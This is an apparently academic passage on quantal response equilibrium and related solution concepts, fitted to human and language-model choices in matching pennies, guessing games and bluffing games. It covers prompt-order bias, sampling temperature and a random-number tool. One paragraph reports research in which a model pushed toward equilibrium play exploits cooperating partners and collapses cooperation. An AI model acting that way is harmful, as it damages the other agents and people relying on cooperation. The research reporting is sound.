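ln(pⱼ/ρⱼ) − ln(pₖ/ρₖ) = (πⱼ − πₖ)/α

where πⱼ and πₖ are the actions' expected payoffs when all players, including the agent itself at later turns, follow their actual policies. Plotting the left side against the payoff differences should give a straight line through zero, with the same slope of 1/α at every decision. The probabilities must be those of the complete program, including any search and any removal of rare moves. If expensive errors turn out to be as common as cheap ones, the agent's noise doesn't have the form that QRE predicts.

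Researchers could run this test exactly in Leduc poker and similar games, where a program can compute every payoff. In Stratego it would take a great deal of computation. Suppose that, after allowing for the reference, Ataraxos's network makes one move ten times as likely as another. In a regularized equilibrium with α = 0.002, the first move would be worth only 0.0046 more, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of winning. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.001 would take about two million simulated games per move for a single position. Larger differences are easier to measure, but they involve moves that the network should almost never play.

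Bakhtin and colleagues tested how well their networks predicted human moves in about 630 games that the imitation policy had not trained on. Diplodocus-High stayed accurate as it grew stronger, while DORA did not. This supports a regularized equilibrium as a model of human players. To show that a QRE also describes Diplodocus, researchers would have to apply the same test to Diplodocus's own moves.

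## Language models' choices tested against the solution concepts

Rationalizability predicts a set of outcomes, while a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) gives a probability for each outcome, so comparing them on the same record of play requires a common scale.

### Scoring a set against a distribution

In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a predicted set of outcomes by the share of observations that fall in the set, minus the share of all possible outcomes that the set covers. In the three-by-three game of the first section, rationalizability predicts one outcome of the nine, (x, l). If players reach it in 55 per cent of plays, as they would in the logit equilibrium at λ = 1, the prediction scores 0.55 − 0.11 = 0.44. In Ann and Bob's coordination game, rationalizability allows every outcome, so it scores zero whatever they do.

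Selten's measure doesn't suit QRE, which gives every outcome some probability and so would always score zero. The alternative is to turn a set of predicted outcomes into a distribution, by spreading most of the probability evenly over the set and a little over everything else, and then calculate how probable the observed choices were. Wright and Leyton-Brown did something similar when they added random errors to Nash equilibrium.

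Ranking models by the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the predicted ones gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood. If the divergence is D, the model assigns a typical observation e^(−D) times the probability that the observed frequencies assign it. Models with more parameters have an advantage, because fitting even a superfluous parameter to N observations lowers the divergence by about 1/(2N). Scoring models on games they were not fitted to removes this advantage.

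In asymmetric matching pennies, all four outcomes are rationalizable, so no record of play could contradict rationalizability. If its prediction is spread evenly over the four outcomes, it is the same as the logit equilibrium at λ = 0. A QRE with a fitted λ can therefore never fit the same data worse, and it should be credited only if it fits the data closely or predicts new data.

### Six models play asymmetric matching pennies

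Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran this game on three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The payoffs were those of the second section multiplied by a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, with k equal to 2, 4 or 8. Each model played both roles and made every decision in a new conversation. The prompt listed both players' earnings, referred to the opponent as "another participant" and contained no instruction to maximize anything.

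A model might choose an action only because it is labelled J or listed first. Foster therefore wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. Each open-weight model gave 1,440 replies for each k and role, and each commercial model gave 360. The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering.

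| | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The models' choices differ from the Nash equilibrium prediction by a statistically significant margin in all 24 cells. All six models show the own-payoff effect, the best-known success of QRE with human subjects. At k = 8, they chose Top 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people playing a game with the same payoff ratios in an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001.

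However, the effect is too strong for the usual form of QRE, in which both players have the same λ and Top cannot be chosen more than about 85 per cent of the time at k = 8 or 68 per cent at k = 4. People also exceeded the limit at k = 8, so this failure is not unique to language models.

#### A held-out comparison

The two values of k allow a small test on held-out data. In the next table, each concept's free parameter is fitted to a model's choices at k = 8, and the score is the KL divergence between the concept's predictions and the model's choices at k = 4, summed over the two roles. The level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and errs at a fixed rate, regardless of how much payoff an error loses. As Row, it expects an even split from Column and plays Top, and as Column, it expects Row to play Top and plays Right.

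| | Any rationalizable action, evenly | Nash equilibrium | Logit QRE, common λ | Level 2 with fixed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Luna | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
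| Average | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

QRE describes every model's choices better than rationalizability does, and five of the six models' choices better than Nash equilibrium does. Level 2 describes five models better than QRE, though only slightly for Nemotron. Gemini is the exception because it chose Top much less often at k = 4 than at k = 8, which a nearly error-free level-2 player would not do. Level 2 was chosen partly in hindsight, since it was already clear which actions the models favoured.

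Some of the models' written reasoning supports the level-k account. Foster read 68 replies in full. In five of its six Row replies, Qwen treated Column's actions as equally likely, which is level-1 reasoning. In all ten of its Column replies, Gemini predicted that Row would choose Top for the large prize, and chose Right in response. Gemini's beliefs in the two roles contradict each other, because in most of its Row replies it judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top the better choice.

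All the sampled replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all of Haiku's replies as Column, instead computed an equilibrium mix and then chose a single action. Each choice is a best response to an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. The belief that the opponent plays that mix would be wrong if the opponent were a copy of the same model, but this is visible only in how often the model chose each action across its replies.

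The models may also have recognized the game. Gemini's reasoning summaries mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 per cent of Row replies at k = 4 and 27 per cent at k = 8. A match with human behaviour is weaker evidence about how a model makes decisions if its training data included descriptions of the experiment.

#### A separate λ for each role

Giving each player a separate λ removes the ceiling on Top's share. Row's λ is then logit(p)/(kq − 1) and Column's is logit(q)/(1 − 2p), where p and q are the observed shares of Top and Left. The estimates below express payoffs in multiples of the base prize and assume that each model correctly expects to face a copy of itself.

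| | Row's λ, k = 4 | Row's λ, k = 8 | Column's λ, k = 4 | Column's λ, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | none | none | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 | none | 33 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Haiku 5.5 | none | 8.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Luna | 11 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | none | none | infinite | infinite |

"None" means that Row mostly chose the action with the lower expected payoff. As Column, Qwen plays Left only 1.6 per cent of the time, so Bottom has a higher expected payoff than Top, yet as Row, Qwen almost always plays Top. No regular QRE allows this, whatever the λ or response function, and neither does M equilibrium. The same is true of four of the six models at k = 4. Either the models' beliefs about one another are wrong, or their choices do not depend on expected payoffs in the way these theories assume.

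The positive estimates of λ are unstable. Row's λ falls by more than half between k = 4 and k = 8 for both Luna and Nemotron. It also depends heavily on how often Column plays Left. If Row played Top 96 per cent of the time, as people did, Row's λ would be 2.3 with Column playing Left 30 per cent of the time and 11 with Column playing it 16 per cent.

The logit form fits poorly even without the assumption of correct beliefs. Suppose Row expects Column to split evenly between its actions, so that Top's expected payoff exceeds Bottom's by 1 at k = 4 and by 3 at k = 8. For every model except Gemini, the λ that fits at k = 4 is at least three times the one that fits at k = 8. These models played Top about as often at k = 4 as at k = 8, whereas a logit player with a fixed λ should play it more often when its advantage is larger.

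Foster found that the size of the prizes also had little effect: a tenfold rise in the base prize moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. If λ were fixed per dollar, that rise would multiply λ by ten in the units used here. Starting from λ = 1 at k = 8, this would lower Top from 84 to 60 per cent and Left from 33 to 13 per cent. A rule that depends on payoff ratios, such as the power version of Luce's, does not predict these changes.

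#### First on the list

At k = 2 the game is symmetric, and QRE and Nash equilibrium both predict that Row plays Top half the time. The pooled shares were close to a half because half the prompts listed Top first, not because any model was mixing. Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its reasoned Row replies, and the commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Under a regular QRE, two actions with equal expected payoffs should be equally likely in each prompt.

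Nemotron kept this habit in the games with larger k, choosing the first-listed action in 95.5 per cent of its replies as Column at k = 4 and k = 8. Anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted its choice, even though its λ of about 0.1 suggests near-random play.

Presentation affected the three open-weight models' choices more when they answered without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. At k = 8, without reasoning, Gemma chose Top 97 per cent of the time, Qwen 65 per cent and Nemotron 55 per cent, so the own-payoff effect in Qwen and Nemotron depends largely on their reasoning before they answer.

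### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

A model might settle on sensible probabilities and still fail to follow them. Foster tested this in a task with no opponent or prizes, by naming two letters in the prompt and instructing the model to choose one of them with a stated probability, from 1/100 to 99/100.

When told to pick a letter with probability 2/3, five of the six reasoning models picked it every time, and Nemotron picked it in 98.8 per cent of replies. When told to mix equally, the models picked the named letter between 51 per cent (Gemini) and 90 per cent (Nemotron) of the time. Gemini picked it 35 per cent of the time on average when the prompt listed it first and 67 per cent when the prompt listed it second.

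The models did not produce random sequences when they were shown their own earlier choices. When the stated probabilities were equal, five of the models switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws.

This matters for testing QRE because QRE predicts how often each action is played. A model that had computed the logit equilibrium at λ = 1, in which Top is played 84 per cent of the time, would probably play Top every time. Near-certain choices therefore don't show that a model estimated a much lower payoff for the alternative.

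Foster then let the models request a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, all six did so almost every time, and the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what sampling error alone would produce. In matching pennies, where they were not told to mix, some models requested a number much less often. The table also shows how much an opponent could gain over the equilibrium payoff, as a percentage of that payoff. To estimate this gain, Foster chose the best reply to half of a model's answers to each prompt and scored that reply against the other half.

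| | Requests a number, k = 4 and 8 | Top with tool, k = 8 | Left with tool, k = 8 | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55% | 11% | 26% | −2% |
| Luna | 85% | 58% | 16% | 24% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 53% | 31% | 56% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 78% | 0.3% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 74% | 9% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 99% | 9% | 24% | 11% |

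With the tool, none of Haiku's shares at k = 4 or k = 8 differs significantly from Nash equilibrium, and the remaining gains for opponents of Haiku and Luna are within the margin of error. Nemotron calls the tool nearly every time but still plays Left far too often as Column. Gemma mostly doesn't use it and keeps playing Top. A developer can therefore change which concept best describes a model by adding one tool, without changing the payoffs or the network's weights.

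Nemotron was the most exploitable model without the tool, although its overall share of Left, 47 per cent, looks the most random in the first table. An opponent who knows the listing order can predict Nemotron's choice. A solution concept fitted to pooled frequencies does not capture this predictability, because it treats the 12 prompts as one game.

### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

In a QRE, players randomize independently. *Correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows their choices to depend on each other. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately recommends to each player her action from the pair. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

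Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax the requirement of obedience. Their definition has two parts:

1. Each action of each player has a slack γ. The expected gain from disobeying a recommendation to take that action, multiplied by how often the mediator makes it, may be at most γ.
2. Among all joint distributions that satisfy these limits, the equilibrium is the one with the highest entropy.

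When every slack γ is zero, this selects one exact correlated equilibrium. When the slacks are very large, all outcomes are equally likely. Despite its name, the concept resembles epsilon-equilibrium as much as QRE, since it limits the gain from deviating and selects the distribution with the highest entropy within that limit. It doesn't require better actions to be played more often.

#### Selten and Chmura's games

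Zhao and colleagues compared their concept with logit QRE on the experiment that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008. The experiment used twelve games, each with two actions per player and a single Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. In each of 108 groups, four people in one role played against four in the other for 200 rounds, with random matching.

Selten and Chmura compared five theories and ranked QRE fourth, ahead of only Nash equilibrium. In 2011 Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data and corrected some errors. Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the other four theories fitted about equally well. A good fit to these games therefore does not support QRE's account of mistakes over its rivals' accounts, some of which assume that people respond to small samples of past play.

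Zhao and colleagues supplemented these human data with 201,600 one-shot choices by six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the mini version of each. The models answered with a single letter at a sampling temperature of 0.8. The table gives the average KL divergence for each kind of pairing.

| | Fitted distributions | Logit QRE | Correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
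| Two models | 432 | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| A person and a model (constructed) | 144 | 0.089 | 0.100 |

Logit QRE's divergence from the observed frequencies is 26 times as large for pairs of models as for people. The probability it predicts for a typical pair of human choices is 99 per cent of the observed frequency, but for a typical pair of models' choices it is only 78 per cent. The people had 200 rounds to learn what others did, whereas the models made each choice without any history, so this gap may reflect the models' lack of experience as well as a different way of choosing.

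Another likely cause is that models choose too consistently. In a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, neither concept can give nearly all the probability to one outcome. For correlated QRE, this follows from the definition. The Nash equilibrium always satisfies the limits on disobedience, so the highest-entropy distribution within those limits must have at least as much entropy as the Nash equilibrium.

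#### More parameters, same data

Correlated QRE's advantage over logit QRE on pairs of models is small, and it comes from fitting and scoring on the same choices. Correlated QRE has four slacks in each of these games, while logit QRE has a single parameter, λ. Because the four outcome frequencies sum to 1, only three can vary freely, so correlated QRE has at most two more parameters that can affect the fit. With 200 pairs of choices per distribution, two superfluous parameters would lower the divergence by about 0.005, most of the 0.007 difference.

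Correlation is also an unlikely explanation. The models saw no shared signal and made their choices in separate requests, and in some cases Zhao and colleagues paired the choices only afterwards. Any benefit must therefore come mainly from the action-specific slacks. In the third group, no person played a model. Its distributions are the product of human and model frequencies, so choices are independent by construction, and logit QRE fits better.

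The human data give the new concept better support. A version with one slack for all players and actions has the same number of parameters as logit QRE, and its average divergence is 0.0072, compared with 0.0093 for logit QRE. This comparison is still in-sample.

Zhao and colleagues also report that correlated QRE fits better than logit QRE in 111 of 147 comparisons on seven larger games, but two of those games need discounting. They give logit QRE an average divergence of 10.6 in a game with nine outcomes and 7.4 in one with 25. Uniform play, which is the logit equilibrium at λ = 0, has a divergence of at most ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in the first game and ln 25 ≈ 3.2 in the second, so their procedure must have missed better values of λ. In the other five games, correlated QRE fits better in 75 of 105 comparisons. It also fits better for all 56 combinations of models in a three-player game, with an average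 divergence of 0.50 against 0.63.

### Games where rationalizability predicts one action

Rationalizability can fail to predict play in a guessing game. Players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and the player closest to 2/3 of the average wins. That target can't exceed 66.7, which rules out higher guesses. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument leaves only 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, a level-2 player guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people most often guess at levels 1 and 2.

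Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, collected 100 independent answers per condition from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1-preview and three Claude models. They used guessing games and the 11–20 game, in which players request an amount of money and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than their opponent. o1-preview reasoned more deeply than people in most conditions, while the other models reasoned less deeply than human subjects typically do.

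In two of their three games, every language model could pick the best number when the prompt supplied the other players' choices. This suggests that the models' errors came more from failing to predict opponents, which level-k models describe, than from comparing payoffs incorrectly, which QRE describes. Some language models also misread the rules, ignoring the multiplier and giving a stock answer. When Lee and Kader repeated the game with feedback, GPT-4, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved towards the Nash equilibrium.

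These models are now old, and later work suggests that more capable models come closer to the sharp prediction. In *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026), models of different sizes played the guessing game repeatedly, and the larger ones were better at tracking their opponents' next moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models across providers and generations on a set of games that included guessing games with multipliers of 2/3 and 1/2, and reports convergence in the competitive games. Zhao and colleagues' three-action game has one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reached in 98 to 99 per cent of plays among themselves.

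However, the rationalizable guess of 0 can be a mistake. Against people who guess 22 and 33, the best reply is well above 0, so a model that believes it is more rational than its opponents should guess higher. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* reports that language models hold this belief. A moderate guess from such a model would be evidence of a belief about people, not of shallow reasoning or a low λ.

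A player's guess in a beauty contest is often not enough to identify the reasoning behind it. One player guesses 22 because she expects level-1 opponents. Another rules out everything above 66.7, assumes that the others choose evenly from what remains, and also arrives at 22. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, distinguish the two by what human players write to their teammates. Under their coding rules, "playing above 66 makes no sense" counts as dominance reasoning, while an argument that starts from an average guess of 50 does not. Researchers could apply the same rules to a model's written reasoning if that reasoning is a fair record of how the model reached its answer.

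The Traveler's Dilemma would distinguish the concepts more clearly, because a larger penalty lowers the claims in a logit equilibrium but leaves the rationalizable claim at 2. Running a model at several penalties would show whether its claims change with the penalty for being undercut. Researchers could then fit λ at one penalty and test the fitted value on the others.

Iterated deletion is better justified for agents that learn by repeated play. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses the procedure to bound the long-run prices of pricing algorithms that learn to avoid dominated prices. The procedure removes a price only if some other single price earns more whatever remaining prices the other sellers choose, so it may leave more prices than full rationalizability would. As in Bernheim's result on repeated play, the sellers don't have to reason about one another.

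On the present evidence, rationalizability best describes play when an agent has had time to learn or when a strong reasoning model faces a game with a single obvious solution. Level-k models better describe unfamiliar one-shot play, in both the guessing game and matching pennies. None of these guessing-game studies fitted a logit equilibrium to the language models' guesses, so QRE has not yet had a fair test there.

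### What training does to the predictions

Researchers call a language model a base model before it is trained on human ratings and an aligned model afterwards. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models as predictors of human choices. They gave each model the rules of a game and the play so far, and read off the probability it assigned to each action as the next word. They scored each model by the correlation between these probabilities and people's actual choices.

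| Human choices | Base model predicts better | Aligned model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games with two actions each | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries, with no opponent | 28 | 62 |

The reversal also appears within multi-round games. In the first round of bargaining the aligned model wins 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on it loses 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that ratings favour behaviour people approve of, while a history of play brings out retaliation and other habits people don't endorse. In the one-shot games, human choices correlate with Nash equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'.

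These results concern models' predictions of people, which can differ from how the models would play themselves. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the probabilities, so a model can score well while being far too confident. All the models have public weights, and in the multi-round games people were mostly playing against language models without knowing it. Within those limits, the one-shot results suggest that training on ratings moves a model's probabilities towards equilibrium, and that a λ fitted to an assistant may not hold for its base model.

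Shapira and colleagues explain the shift with a formula that has the same form as the logit response with a reference strategy from the section on regularized games. The base model is the reference, and a reward learned from human ratings replaces the payoff. The trained model's choices are therefore graded by approval, and errors that lose more of the game's payoff need not be rarer.

Equilibrium play can also be present in a model without appearing in its choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, identify an internal mechanism that suppresses equilibrium play and change how the model plays by controlling that mechanism directly. If they are right, some departures from Nash equilibrium come from a systematic influence on the choice, and treating them as noise would misidentify the cause of a low λ.

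Pushing the mechanism towards Nash equilibrium made a model more exploitative in settings that reward cooperation, and one such model caused cooperation to collapse among the others. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that a model can play close to Nash equilibrium and still systematically exploit its partners, so they don't accept equilibrium frequencies alone as evidence of safety.

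## What a fitted noise parameter measures

A fitted λ, which researchers often read as a measure of how rational a player is, depends on both the player's choices and the researcher's assumptions about the player's utility function, beliefs and pattern of errors. For a language model, it also depends on the sampling settings and the set of prompts.

### Fitting λ

Maximum-likelihood estimation finds the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. If a player's actions have expected payoffs πⱼ and she takes action aₜ on occasion t, the logarithm of that probability is

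Σₜ [λπ(aₜ) − ln Σⱼ exp(λπⱼ)]

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

average of π(aₜ) = Σⱼ pⱼ(λ)πⱼ

where pⱼ(λ) is the logit probability of action j. The fitted λ is therefore the one at which a logit player would earn, on average, what the player's actual choices earn. Nothing else about the choices affects the estimate. In the three-by-three game, suppose Ann faces Bob's l, so that x, y and z pay 3, 1 and 0. She gets λ = 1 if she plays them 84, 11 and 4 per cent of the time, as the logit rule predicts. She also gets λ = 1 if she plays x 88 per cent of the time and z 12 per cent, and so makes only the more expensive mistake. If her choices earn less than random play would, the best λ that isn't negative is 0.

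Expected payoffs in a game depend on what the other players do, and there are two common ways to handle this. One calculates each action's payoff from the opponents' observed frequencies and then fits λ as above. The other requires all the players' probabilities to form a QRE and searches along the principal branch for the point that best fits the data. Turocy applied both to an experiment Jack Ochs published in 1995, which used a version of matching pennies. Row wins 4 points for one match and 1 for the other, and Column wins 1 point for a mismatch.

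| Rounds | Top | Left | λ from observed frequencies | λ from the equilibrium path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.01 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.34 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | 0 | about 1,000,000 |

In the last four rounds, Top had the higher expected payoff for Row and Left did for Column, but players in both roles chose the other action more often. The first method therefore returns a λ of 0, the value for random play. The equilibrium path runs from even play to the Nash equilibrium, where Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left 20 per cent of the time. The data lie nearest to the Nash end, so the second method returns a practically infinite λ, which corresponds to perfectly rational play.

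Small samples add uncertainty even when the model is right. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each, with a true λ of 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. The other method's estimates averaged 1.35, so it tends to underestimate λ.

### What λ absorbs

Any influence on choices that the model omits can change λ. The simplest example is the unit of payoff. In Ochs's experiment, a point was worth four times as much money to Column as to Row. For the first 16 rounds, the estimate of λ is 1.85 with payoffs measured in 1982 cents. Measured in points, the same estimate is 0.51 for Row and 2.06 for Column, so whether the two roles are equally precise depends on the unit.

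The fitted λ also depends on the curvature of utility that the analyst assumes. Turocy takes an example from a 2002 paper by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, in which Row chooses between a safe action that pays 200 or 160 and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. Against an opponent who splits evenly, the risky action pays 10 more on average. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey estimated that utility rises with the payoff to the power 0.56, and that λ is about 6.7 when utilities run from 0 to 1. A player with these parameters takes the safe action 68 per cent of the time. An analyst who equated utility with money would report λ = 0, because the player favours the action that pays less on average. The analyst could estimate risk aversion and λ together, but not very precisely. In Turocy's 30 simulated samples of 100 plays, the estimated risk-aversion parameter ranged from 0.35 to 0.91 around a true value of 0.44.

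Wrong beliefs have a similar effect. The Column player, for example, looked noisier than she was because she underestimated how often Row would play Top. Friedman (2019) asked subjects for their beliefs and found that the biases differed between the two roles of a game, even though all subjects saw and played the same games. A difference between Row's and Column's fitted λ may therefore come from the role rather than the player.

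*Homogeneity Bias* points out that experimenters usually estimate one λ for a whole pool of subjects, although people in a large group are likely to differ. An earlier example showed that when random and precise players are mixed, the fitted λ can fall as the stakes rise. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) found little support for the logit model's predictions about the effect of payoff size, but found that the model fit significantly better when λ could differ between people.

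Inattention can produce the same pattern within one person. Suppose a player choosing between two actions reads the payoff table half the time and guesses the other half. If she always takes the better action when she reads the table, she takes it 75 per cent of the time overall, regardless of the stakes. Her fitted λ is 1.10 if the better action pays 1 more and 0.11 if it pays 10 more, although she behaves the same way in both cases.

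### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of token j is proportional to exp(zⱼ/T), where zⱼ is its score. Suppose the model names its action in a single token and the scores are linear in expected payoffs, so that zⱼ = βπⱼ + c. The constant c cancels, and

Pr(j) = exp(βπⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(βπₖ/T)

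This is the logit rule with λ = β/T. A model with β = 0.8 has a λ of 0.8 at T = 1, 1.6 at T = 0.5 and 4 at T = 0.2. As T approaches 0, λ grows without limit, and the probability that the model takes the action with the highest payoff approaches 1. Whoever runs the model chooses T, so only β is a property of the model itself.

Scores need not be linear in payoffs. If the model also adds b to the score of the first-listed action, the log odds of that action over the other are (βd + b)/T, where d is that action's payoff advantage. Lowering the temperature then amplifies both the bias and the response to payoffs. If the model reasons before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the final token may be nearly certain once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, so λ has no simple relation to T.

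### Pooling different prompts

Suppose A pays 1 more than B, and a model always answers A to half of the prompts and B to the other half. Pooled across prompts, each answer appears 50 per cent of the time, so the fitted λ is 0, the value for a player who chooses at random, even though the prompt determines every answer. If three quarters of the prompts were ones the model answers with A, the fitted λ would be ln 3, or about 1.10, so the estimate depends on the researcher's mix of prompts.

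Balancing the order of actions can make a bias look like noise. Careful experimenters list each action first in half of their prompts, so that a bias towards the first-listed action doesn't favour either action overall. But a model that always picks the first-listed action, as some of Foster's nearly did, will then appear to choose at random. Repeating each prompt many times separates bias from noise, because noise makes the answers to the same prompt vary, while the bias makes answers differ between prompts that list the actions in different orders.

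### Errors that can explain anything

A close fit need not support the model behind λ. Haile and colleagues proved that, in any single finite game, freely chosen errors can produce any choice probabilities that give each action some chance. This holds even if the errors must average zero and either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action.

The example in the second section, in which an action that paid 1 less than the alternative looked better 90 per cent of the time, used independent errors. One can get the same result with identically distributed errors:

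1. Draw the better action's error evenly from the range −10 to 10.
2. Add 2 to get the worse action's error. If the total exceeds 10, subtract 20, which brings it back to the bottom of the range.
3. Each error, taken alone, is now evenly distributed between −10 and 10.
4. The worse action's error is higher by 2 in 90 per cent of draws and lower by 18 in the other 10 per cent. It again looks better 90 per cent of the time.

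One can match any other percentage by changing the range. More data from the same game don't help, since the construction can match any observed frequencies.

Haile and colleagues conclude that a test of QRE can rule out outcomes only through the restrictions a researcher places on the errors, but they do not present this as an argument against QRE. The usual logit form with one λ is a strong restriction in most games, because it allows only a curve of outcomes. In asymmetric matching pennies, few pairs of frequencies lie near that curve. But in one three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper, a player's logit equilibria include almost any split between two of the actions, provided that one is at least as frequent as the other. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the outcomes a model allows before treating a good fit as a success.

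#### Regular responses

Regular QRE, which Goeree and colleagues proposed in response, rules out such errors through its monotonicity axiom, so data can violate it. *S Equilibrium* (2023) includes one game in which a logit QRE matches subjects' average choices perfectly and another in which no regular QRE can account for them.

But the axioms are themselves assumptions about errors. Haile and colleagues note that larger payoffs might come with larger errors and similar actions with similar errors, and either can violate monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues reply that such violations are rare in practice.

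#### One error distribution for several games

The other answer is to hold the error distribution fixed while the payoffs change, an assumption called invariance. Whatever the distribution is, choices must then shift towards the actions whose payoffs improve. If a player's expected payoffs change from πⱼ to π′ⱼ and her choice probabilities from pⱼ to p′ⱼ, invariance implies

Σⱼ (p′ⱼ − pⱼ)(π′ⱼ − πⱼ) ≥ 0

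*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) bases its test on cyclic monotonicity, which extends this condition to any number of games. With two actions, it only requires that an action not become rarer when its advantage grows. Claude Haiku 5.5 fails this test in Foster's experiment. When k rose from 4 to 8, Top's advantage over Bottom rose from −0.22 to 0.34 times the base prize, given how often Haiku played Left as Column. But the share of games in which Haiku played Top fell from 98.6 to 95.0 per cent, or almost three standard errors. If Haiku's beliefs about how a copy of itself would play were correct, no fixed error distribution could explain the fall.

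People's choices often fail such tests too. According to Haile and colleagues, researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game, so they don't test whether one value fits every version. A single error distribution explained how claims varied with the penalty in the Traveler's Dilemma, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed distribution in their 2002 experiment. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution changes with the scale of payoffs or as players gain experience. Fitting one λ across games makes QRE testable, and the results suggest that λ is often not a stable trait of the player.

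### An audit of fitted values

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, used λ to score seven language models from 1,855 games among them. The first version, released in March 2026, compared the models' λ values with a human range of 1.0 to 2.5 and reported that their bluffing converged to within 4 per cent of equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then checked the results against the models' raw replies and published a corrected version that withdraws both claims.

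In the bluffing game Strategic Claim, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and then claims a number, which may be higher than the one received. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

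#### Recorded moves that nobody made

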